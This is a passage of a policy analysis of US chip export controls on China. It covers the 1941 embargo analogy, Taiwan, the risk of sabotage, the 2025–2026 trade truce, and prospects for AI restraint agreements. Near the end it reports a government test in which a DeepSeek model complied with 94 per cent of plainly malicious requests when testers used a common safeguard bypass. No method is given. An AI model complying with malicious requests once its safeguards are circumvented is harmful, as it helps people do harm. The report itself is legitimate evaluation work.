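Scholars also disagree about what Washington intended. Lehmann (2009) finds that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy that began soon after the First World War. In the interview, Copeland said that Japan offered major concessions to restore trade and that President Franklin Roosevelt came close to a deal three times. He thinks Roosevelt held back to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If so, Washington knowingly accepted a higher risk of war in the Pacific to serve a larger aim in Europe, and the embargo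 is a poor example of a government provoking a war by accident.

Japan's decision is also a puzzle for the standard bargaining model, in which a rising state should wait. Japan's economy had grown from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. Monteiro and Debs explain the decision by a different commitment problem. A dominant state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its control of the resources its rival needs. The weaker state expects to lose part of whatever it produces, so it invests too little. This underinvestment makes peace wasteful, as war is. If peace wastes more than war would, the two states cannot reach a bargain.

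In a simple case of their two-period model, an investment of I produces 2√I. A state sure of keeping everything it produces invests 1, produces 2 and gains 1. A state with only a 0.3 chance of winning a war can secure only 30 per cent of what it produces, so it invests 0.09 and produces 0.6, for a combined gain to both states of 0.51. Peace therefore wastes 0.49 in the second period, which is worth 0.44 today. If war costs each state 0.1 in each period, its total cost today is 0.38, which is less than the waste under peace, so no peaceful bargain exists. A state with a 0.6 chance of winning would invest more, and peace would hold because it would waste only about 0.14 in today's terms.

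If Monteiro and Debs are right, a weak China could be dangerous even while it was rising. But in their model the winner of a war can invest freely afterwards, so the argument applies to China only if victory would solve its supply problem. China would have much less reason to hope for that now than Japan did in 1941.

| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and advanced chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing supply | Stocks run out within about two years | Chips already in use keep working for years |
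| Substitutes | Very little domestic or synthetic oil | Weaker domestic chips and smuggled ones |
| What conquest might supply | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | Fragile plants that need foreign machines, parts and software |
| Other trade | Mostly cut off | Mostly continues |
| Way to earn relief | Leave China and Indochina | Licences for some chips, none for the best |
| Size of economy compared with the American one | 23 per cent | Somewhat under two-thirds |
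| Nuclear weapons | Neither country | Both countries |

Most of these differences make war less likely now. One exception is that Japan, unlike China, knew what Washington wanted, although complying would have meant giving up most of its empire. China is also a much stronger opponent than Japan was, so it has a better chance of winning a war but less need to fight one to be taken seriously.

Nuclear weapons may matter more than everything else in the table. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile, because nobody could test such a plan realistically and the rival could use decoys and other means of delivery. If he is right,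 China could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion, though it would have to fear worse terms over trade or Taiwan.

In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack first.

### Do the controls put Taiwan at greater risk?

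Many people have thought that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips protects it, because a war would cut off China as well as everyone else. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the controls weaken this protection. China can no longer freely buy the best chips, so it would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped, while American AI companies would lose their main supply. An attack could therefore help China catch up.

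They also think China's opportunity to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan may shrink as the United States comes to rely less on Taiwanese factories. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in early 2025, but the chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to have any meaningful independence from Taiwanese factories before 2030. Xi has told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027.

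In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that Taiwan's real protection is the network of suppliers behind TSMC. Its plants need Dutch machines with German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invader would capture factories that could not produce anything. But each Chinese substitute for a Western supplier weakens this deterrent, and Pham and Scholten think broad controls lead China to develop substitutes faster. They apply the security dilemma to supply chains. Each country has good reasons to make itself less dependent on others, but doing so leaves everyone with less to lose from a war.

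This is a good reply to anyone who thinks China would invade to run the factories itself, but not to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, whose argument works just as well if the factories are destroyed. A stronger objection to their argument is that an attack would stop new chips but leave existing ones running. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, so its lead would last for several years after the last shipment left Taiwan. Destroying the factories would come too late to help Chinese leaders much if they thought decisive AI was a year or two away, and they would have less reason to hurry if they thought it was ten years away. The argument is strongest if they expect a breakthrough in roughly three to six years.

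Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, as it did before large AI models existed. They also point to China's fragile economy, its military's recent corruption scandals and little combat experience, and the possibility that its leaders think American talk of imminent general intelligence is exaggerated. The controls therefore probably add little to the danger over Taiwan at present, though they could add more if Beijing became convinced that it was about to fall permanently behind in AI.

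Copeland's advice to sell China chips but not machines could, in principle, preserve the deterrent. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers a similar policy and asks whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The United States and its partners would restrict chipmaking equipment more widely, so that China had to keep importing chips. Washington moved some way towards selling chips but not machines when it approved the H200. But the policy works only if China takes the chips, and Beijing has left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

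### Would the alternative be more dangerous?

Defenders of the controls can cite McCormack and Pascoe's argument that sanctions may smooth a power shift that would otherwise lead to war. In the example above, holding China's future chance of prevailing to 0.55 instead of 0.75 would do that. Nobody has shown that the real shift would have been that large without the controls.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that slower Chinese military modernisation and stronger Taiwanese defences could together delay an invasion. This argument depends on how each side uses the delay. China is building up its forces too, mostly with older chips that the controls do not restrict. A large and visible effort to arm Taiwan could give Beijing another reason to act before that effort was complete.

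Controls may also replace something worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that a state whose rival was close to building AI far beyond human ability would try to disable the project. The state might begin by spying on the developers, then secretly degrade the model's training, launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally bomb them. The paper argues that fear of such attacks could deter both countries from trying to dominate through AI, much as fear of nuclear retaliation restrained the superpowers. It also notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Refusing to sell a chip is mild and easy to reverse compared with any of these steps.

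However, controls make Washington less likely to sabotage Chinese projects, because it has a safer way to keep them behind, and probably make Beijing more likely to sabotage American ones. As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China might refrain from sabotage if it thought it could copy American advances quickly, since it would then never fall far behind. A shortage of compute weakens that confidence, because a country with few chips may be unable to compete even with the same model.

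Delaney breaks the sabotage argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that the danger is large enough to count as a drawback of making China fear a decisive American lead.

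Delaney also doubts that Washington could remove the fear with a promise, because the usual international pressures would no longer constrain the United States once it had overwhelming superiority. It could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system that lacks the same rule, but he thinks it may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. This is an extreme form of the problem in the bargaining model, because the stronger state would never again need the other's consent.

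As an alternative to controls and sabotage, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to slow anyone's progress. A government confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to prevent one, so it could accept looser controls. But nobody knows exactly which weapons such defences would have to stop.

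### Has the damage already been done?

Some defenders accept that the controls reduced trust but argue that the damage was done in October 2022, when Beijing drew its conclusions about the United States. They say that selling chips now would give up the advantage Washington gained from the controls without restoring the trust. Others note that Chinese officials and academics suspected American motives long before 2022, and argue that the controls therefore changed little.

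These two defences are closely connected. In the earlier calculation, Beijing initially put the probability that Washington wanted containment at 0.5, and the controls raised it to 0.6. Had Beijing started at 0.9, the same controls would have raised it only to 0.93. Suppose Washington now loosens the rules, and Beijing thinks a government that wants containment would do this with probability 0.3 and one that fears only weapons with probability 0.5. The estimate of 0.6 then falls to 0.47, but the estimate of 0.93 falls only to 0.89. So if Beijing had nearly made up its mind before 2022, the controls did little harm to trust, and loosening them will restore little. If Beijing was still unsure, the controls did more harm, and loosening them could repair some of it.

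The claim that Washington lost a great deal of trust and cannot recover any therefore needs a further reason why loosening the controls is weaker evidence than tightening them. One reason is that Washington can stop sales at any time, as it did with the H20. Another is that many Chinese commentators took the offer of H200s for a trap. A concession that plainly helped China and that Washington could not easily take back would be more convincing, but for the same reasons it would be harder to get Congress to accept.

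Bresnick criticises the relaxation of the rules because it may give up long-term advantage for short-term stability. That is a reasonable worry, but it implies that relaxing the rules can bring at least some stability. The argument that the harm has already been done also defends only existing rules, not new ones, and Beijing treated the remote-access rule of November 2026 as a new breach of what the two presidents had agreed.

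### What would tell these explanations apart

The ways in which controls could harm trust imply different results when Washington loosens them.

| If the main problem is | Loosening should help if | Evidence against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What Beijing believes about American aims | It is costly and hard to reverse | Such a concession leaves Chinese suspicion unchanged |
| A closing window | China gains enough compute to expect to keep up | Chinese leaders expect to catch up anyway |
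| Lost trade | Chinese companies buy the chips and come to rely on them | China takes no greater risks as its dependence falls |

Beijing blocked most of the H200 chips, so China gained little compute and little new dependence. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about a closing window or lost trade. It provides somewhat more about beliefs, because a government that trusted the offer would have had less reason to refuse it, though Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

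Better evidence would come from areas unrelated to chips. If the controls persuaded Beijing that Washington was generally hostile, China should have become less willing after October 2022 to accept American assurances on military or financial matters too. No such change should appear if Beijing had made up its mind long before. If China fears falling behind in AI, its military preparations, for example, should speed up after American breakthroughs or as the Arizona factories near completion. Preparations that track Taiwanese elections and the Communist Party's calendar would point to politics instead.

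The most direct evidence would be records of what Chinese leaders told one another in private. Historians have such records for Japan in 1941, including notes of the conferences at which its leaders chose war, but they still disagree about how much the oil embargo mattered.

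## Can the controls be traded away in a wider bargain?

A government that restricts chips purely to prevent a power shift should not trade the restrictions for soybean purchases or lower tariffs, because neither would slow its rival down. If it wants the restrictions as leverage, it should give them up once it is offered enough in return. American and Chinese officials have been trading export controls since the spring of 2025, and their deals show which controls Washington was willing to give up.

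### Controls and counter-controls in 2025

By then China had its own export-control system, which CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* dates to a 2020 law modelled heavily on the American one. In 2023 Beijing began to require licences to export several raw materials, including gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned sales of some of them to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

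Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. Manufacturers use these 17 metals in small amounts, mainly in powerful magnets for car motors, missiles and industrial machines. After Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April 2025, China began to require licences for several of the heavier metals, and exports slowed immediately. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped rare-earth exports entirely, according to CSIS. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software and of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear military use.

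In June both sides backed down. China promised licences for rare earths, and the United States lifted its newest controls and agreed to license Nvidia's H20. CSIS thinks Washington also promised, at least implicitly, to issue no new export controls on China.

If that promise was made, it lasted three months, until BIS announced the affiliates rule on 29 September. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed firm could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025).

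China replied on 9 October with rules that closely copied the American ones. They were its first controls on foreign-made rare-earth goods (Jones Day, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, 2025). *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required a company anywhere in the world to get Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, such as $2 of dysprosium in a $2,000 motor.

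Under the notice, Beijing would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users and to companies at least half owned by firms on its own control lists. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. Beijing could therefore have threatened the supply chain behind Nvidia's chips, much as Washington restricts the one behind Huawei's.

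### What the truce covered

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension of the affiliates rule on television that day, before any statement from BIS, which wrote the rule.

| Control | Terms in November 2025 | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended for one year | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
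| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | Suspended for one year | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 November 2026 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth licensing of April 2025 | Kept, with easier licences promised | In force; US officials report short deliveries |
| US chip and equipment controls | Not in the published terms | In force, with new limits on remote access |

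The two governments mostly gave up measures they had only recently announced. BIS suspended the affiliates rule 41 days after publishing it, and the parts of the Chinese notice that covered foreign-made goods, due to take effect on 1 December, never did. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the affiliates rule as the only export control that Washington would relax, and does not mention AI chips or the machines that make them.

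The official accounts also differ. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and four other materials, which meant "the de facto removal" of the controls it had imposed since 2023. Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025), which reports the Chinese ministry's version, mentions only the measures of 9 October. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking the deal even if both kept to their own version of it.

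### The truce in 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that China responded by putting ten American firms on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and by barring 46 American firms from government contracts. Exporters may not supply the ten with dual-use goods, and companies outside China may not pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them.

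On 23 September Bessent announced that the trade truce would run for two more months, to 10 January 2027, while the governments explored "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports. On 9 November China also extended its suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to that date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), along with its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against 27 American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

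A week later BIS filed the remote-access rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had threatened countermeasures on 17 November, and it could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. But on 24 November it extended that pause as well.

Beijing had a lot to retaliate for. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies would have got nearly a third of their advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Zhao Minghao, the Fudan scholar, told the newspaper that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch".

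China may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule, but the truce expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before the 17 February deadline for data-centre operators to obtain licences. Unless the two presidents extend the truce again, perhaps at the G20 summit in Florida in December, Beijing will have to decide before it knows how much compute its companies will lose.

### Which side could hold out longer?

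In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that American chip controls would outlast China's rare-earth controls if both sides used them fully. A rare-earth ban is strongest when it begins, because rising prices then lead governments and investors to pay for new mines and refineries. After China's 2010 dispute with Japan, prices rose tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers. A ban also hurts Chinese manufacturers, because domestic traders hoard material and raise its price. By contrast, the chip controls stay effective because American chips keep improving, so a Chinese company that matches one generation is still behind the next.

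| | United States and allies without Chinese rare earths | China without restricted chips and machines |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts to hurt | Within weeks or months | Over several years |
| What there is to fall back on | Government stocks for several months of some defence production; about a year's supply at Hyundai and Kia | Chips already in use, smuggled chips, weaker domestic ones |
| When replacements could arrive | Early 2030s if planned projects succeed; probably later for dysprosium and terbium | After 2030 for extreme ultraviolet machines, by Somala's estimate |
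| Main obstacle | Complicated refining, small markets, cheap Chinese competition | Machines and memory that few companies in the world can make |

Camba's main argument is good, because engineers outside China already know how to refine rare earths, whereas nobody in China has yet mass-produced chips with a domestic extreme ultraviolet machine. Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He describes China's rare-earth controls as blunt, but the October 2025 notice distinguished between military users, chipmakers and humanitarian buyers. He also argues that Chinese purchases pay for the next generation of American chips, but this is true only while China is buying. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China.

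Even if Camba is right about endurance, Beijing can still win concessions. Suppose a total rare-earth ban would cost the United States 10 units in the first year, with the loss halving each year after that as replacements arrived. Suppose strict chip controls would cost China 2 units in the first year, with the loss growing by 1 unit each year. After two years, the United States would have lost 15 units and China 5. China's total loss would overtake the American one only in the fifth year, but after ten years China would have lost 65 units and the United States about 20. A US government that could wait ten years should refuse to bargain, but a president who will leave office in just over two years would be tempted to settle.

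This may be why Washington paused the affiliates rule so quickly. Camba himself accepts that the rare-earth threat secured the pause and was not irrational.

### An arms race in export controls

CSIS describes the events of 2025 as part of an arms race. The United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia evade export controls. China built up its own lists and licences over roughly the same period.

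Trading controls away makes the race worse, because a government that expects to bargain over controls has a reason to first create new ones that it is willing to withdraw. In autumn 2025, China suspended month-old rules of its own in exchange for the suspension of a six-week-old American rule. China also suspended some older measures, such as its ban on selling gallium to the United States, but the broadest controls that either side suspended had not existed in August.

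The threats can do lasting damage even after both sides withdraw them. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software for only a few weeks in 2025, but Beijing moved money into Chinese alternatives and continued after the restriction ended. China has also used its new system against other countries. It restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent in the first two months.

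CSIS mainly objects that the United States has damaged its own credibility. If officials call a control essential to national security and then trade it for economic concessions, allies will doubt the next one. A Dutch minister asked to give up some of ASML's sales has to consider whether Washington will later lift the same restriction in a deal with Beijing.

American presidents used CoCom's controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated behaviour, so CSIS exaggerates when it claims that export controls were "never treated as bargaining chips" in the past. But the recent deals link controls to ordinary trade much more explicitly.

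CSIS recommends that the two governments negotiate rules for export controls in general, such as how to add and remove companies, how to check buyers and how far each country's law may apply abroad. Both governments could keep their best controls under such an agreement. The rules on applying laws abroad would be the hardest to agree on, since the American chip controls depend on applying American law abroad.

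### Can Washington promise relief?

Leverage requires assurance, a believable promise that the pressure will stop if the target complies. China has little reason to pay for relief that it expects to lose. If relief is worth 1 unit a year to Beijing, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain now, permanent relief is worth 10 units. If there is an even chance each year that Washington will take it back, it is worth only

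1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

A president can loosen most chip controls without Congress, because BIS can change its licensing policy at any time. A successor can tighten them again just as easily. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He presumably meant to reassure Xi, but his term ends in January 2029, and a Chinese company planning a data centre has to look beyond that date.

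Congress is about to make the promise harder still. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). If the act's ban on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips took effect at the start of 2027, it would last until at least the middle of 2028, so Trump could not offer China those chips for most of his remaining time in office. Faisal reports that Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so Trump could still approve an H200 sale but could not guarantee that it would go through.

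Coercion needs both a believable threat to keep the controls and a believable promise to lift them. Putting the controls into law strengthens the threat but weakens the promise, because a president can no longer drop them alone. A policy meant only to deny China the technology needs no such promise, so it loses nothing. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing condemned the bills in July. The bills do leave Trump free to keep the affiliates rule suspended, which may help explain why Beijing still extended the truce in September.

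The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made its own concession temporary. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) brings the affiliates rule back automatically when the suspension runs out, unless BIS acts. This protects Washington if China breaks the deal, but it also means that the relief would end if a distracted government did nothing.

The remote-access rule raises a different doubt. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing wanted to uphold what the two presidents had agreed and recognised that American agencies have "different practices". If he meant that one agency had acted without regard to the truce, he was probably wrong, since BIS says the Treasury helped draft the rule, and the treasury secretary negotiates the truce. Washington probably thought that the truce did not cover remote access,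 or that China would not abandon the truce over the rule.

Washington was right under the published terms, because it had promised only to suspend the affiliates rule. But CSIS reports that after Busan, Washington effectively paused every export-control action that might affect China, and Beijing may have thought this was part of the deal. An unwritten promise is easy to make, and neither side can later prove what it covered.

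Slow licensing weakens American promises further. In a CSIS survey of chip and technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence. A Chinese buyer might therefore wait half a year for relief that a new rule could cancel in the meantime.

### Can Beijing promise rare earths?

China's promises have similar weaknesses. American officials said in September 2026 that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China kept its licensing system, so it can slow deliveries by processing applications more slowly, without announcing a restriction. The United States would see the shortage but could not easily show that Beijing had caused it on purpose.

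Beijing also faces a commitment problem. If Camba is right that new refineries could weaken its advantage by the early 2030s, Beijing has a reason to use that advantage before it fades. Its choice of targets in June 2026 is consistent with that motive. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington has funded to replace Chinese supply, so cutting them off from Chinese goods may delay the replacement as well as punish the Pentagon.

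Even a sincere Chinese promise could leave the United States worse off. Cheap and reliable Chinese exports are the main reason other countries built so few refineries. If investors believed supplies were safe for a decade, they would probably abandon some of the new projects, and the United States would become more dependent on a promise it could not enforce. Washington therefore has good reason to keep paying for refineries during a truce, just as Beijing keeps paying for chip factories.

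### Keep them or trade them?

The case for refusing to bargain over the controls is strongest when China could take back its concession but the United States could not. An H200 sold to China keeps working for years, whereas China can withdraw a rare-earth licence a month after granting it. If the two governments trade chips for licences and the deal collapses, China keeps the chips and the United States is short of magnets again.

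Opponents of trading also argue that each concession teaches Beijing to apply more pressure. The record only partly supports this. China did announce much broader rare-earth controls four months after it won concessions in June 2025, but it was responding to a new American rule. In November 2026 Washington restricted remote access despite the rare-earth threat, so China's leverage did not amount to a veto.

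The best argument for trading the controls away is that they will lose value anyway. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient software are already weakening Washington's hold over AI. If so, it would make sense to trade some relief while China still wants it and use the time to build refineries. Chatham House does not recommend this. It thinks restricting chips and bargaining with them both put too much weight on hardware, and it would add controls on cloud access and on the use of finished models.

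So far Washington has mostly bargained with its less important controls. It suspended the affiliates rule and, according to CSIS, traded away restrictions on the H20, but it has not offered the B200 or the most advanced chipmaking machines in any published deal. This is roughly what one would expect from a government that wants to prevent a power shift and will bargain over whatever it considers less important to that aim. The H200 fits less well, since Trump allowed its sale to China a month after the truce for a share of the revenue, with no announced Chinese concession.

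A larger bargain would be difficult because Beijing would probably concede much more for chipmaking machines than for the H200s, most of which it has left in Hong Kong. The machines are what Washington has the most reason to withhold if it wants to slow China down, because each one adds to China's output for decades.

Remote access would be easier to trade. Chinese companies want it, BIS can already approve it case by case, and a data centre in Malaysia can end it as quickly as Beijing can stop a shipment of magnets. But even this concession could not be fully undone, because a Chinese company would keep any model it had trained before losing access.

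## Do the controls help or hinder agreements to restrain AI?

In their trade deals of 2025 and 2026, Washington and Beijing mostly withdrew threats against each other. A restraint agreement, in which states limit how they develop or use AI, would require more, because each side would have to give up something it could do with the technology and believe that its rival had done the same. Some supporters of the chip controls expect the controls to bring China to such an agreement eventually, while some critics think the controls have ruled one out.

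### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open an AI dialogue, according to Fudan University. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire writes that Washington sent technical experts who set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* supports part of this account by reporting that a department of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led Beijing's delegation. But a White House official and a State Department envoy led the American delegation, so the contrast may have been less sharp than McGuire suggests.

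In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. The two governments' dialogue on AI lapsed when Trump took office, and in mid-2026 Asia Society still considered the Lima statement their only concrete understanding on AI.

Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), which also reports that the US trade representative said chip controls had not come up. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

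At the White House in September, Xi urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ even on whether to call it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, as the American text does, or an "AI" dialogue, as the Chinese text does. Washington kept advanced chips out of the accompanying trade talks, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

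After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

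This record shows that some AI agreements are possible while the controls stand. Beijing went ahead in Shenzhen three days after BIS filed the remote-access rule. But the agreements so far have required very little of either side.

### Easy promises and hard ones

A small calculation shows why cheap agreements are poor evidence about expensive ones. Suppose an agreement is worth v a year to a state that keeps it, and cheating would add g a year until the other side found out. The chance of discovery each year is d, and discovery ends the agreement. If a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain now, keeping the agreement is worth 10v in total, and cheating is worth (v + g)/(0.1 + 0.9d). Keeping it is better when

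g < 9dv.

Neither government wanted to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons, so neither had much to gain from breaking the promise in the Lima statement (g was close to zero). Such a promise holds even if nobody can check it. The incident channel is similar, because each government decides for itself what to report.

McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding seems to go further, but an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is also "involved", so it may restrict either military very little.

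By contrast, a state could gain a good deal by secretly breaking a cap on the largest training runs or a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. If the agreement is worth 1 and cheating adds 3, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching the cheater each year to deter cheating. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the cheater gains nothing decisive before anyone notices.

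### Widening the gap until China wants limits

McGuire argues that Beijing will not accept hard limits while it believes it can catch up. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that the Soviet Union's concessions weakened it. He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the controls and hope Beijing responds in good faith. It could wait for an AI scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the superpowers agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls, while refusing to discuss the controls in safety talks.

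He prefers pressure. If the American lead were wide and growing, Beijing would fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it. Beijing would also keep its promises, because it would expect better American models to expose cheating. In the condition above, China's v would rise, and its g would fall because a few hidden chips could not close a two-year gap.

This account of why China would sign is coherent, but it gives the United States much less reason to sign. A country two years ahead has less to fear from its rival's AI, so an agreement that also limited its own would be worth less to it. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American lead was then well under a year, and a longer lead would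 give a president more to protect.

McGuire's best answer is that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. Washington would want that even if it had a large lead in AI. But the most obvious rule, a ban on publishing the weights of models that could help terrorists do this, would mainly restrict Chinese companies, which publish more of their best models than American companies do. Washington would have to offer to limit itself in some other area.

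Nuclear history also fits the argument poorly. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States for six decades, and as McGuire himself says, it has long refused substantive arms control. Being behind mostly led it to build more weapons. It did sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when it was far behind the United States, which signed on the same day. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has not ratified it either.

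### A lead as room for caution

A second argument for the controls applies even if China signs no agreement. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to write the rules. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best from a position of strength. As an American developer, it also stands to gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fall behind.

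A pause for safety work is easier to accept when the American lead over China is longer. If American companies spent six months on extra safety work while China carried on, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months and an 18-month lead to a year.

However, nothing forces anyone to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and American companies are still releasing much stronger models, so they do not seem to have slowed down. American companies' closest competitors are usually one another. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners. A lead over China would not relieve that pressure unless Washington restrained all the American companies together.

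The United States can also exercise some caution without a larger lead. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. Even if the review delayed American progress by the full 30 days, it would use up only about an eighth of an eight-month lead.

The controls could have the opposite effect on the country that is behind. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If competition causes such carelessness, pushing these companies further behind could make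 it worse. Their models would also be weaker, which would limit the harm, but some dangerous abilities may not require the best model.

Under this argument, the country leading in AI might still want limits on its own AI, because being ahead does not make a dangerous model safe. It could impose many of those limits through domestic law, without China's consent.

### Do the controls drive cooperation out?

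In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so. No global rules can work without China, and Triolo thinks a government under technological siege will not help write them. He traces the controls to AI safety researchers who proposed restricting compute to prevent misuse by anyone. American officials later applied the idea mainly to China.

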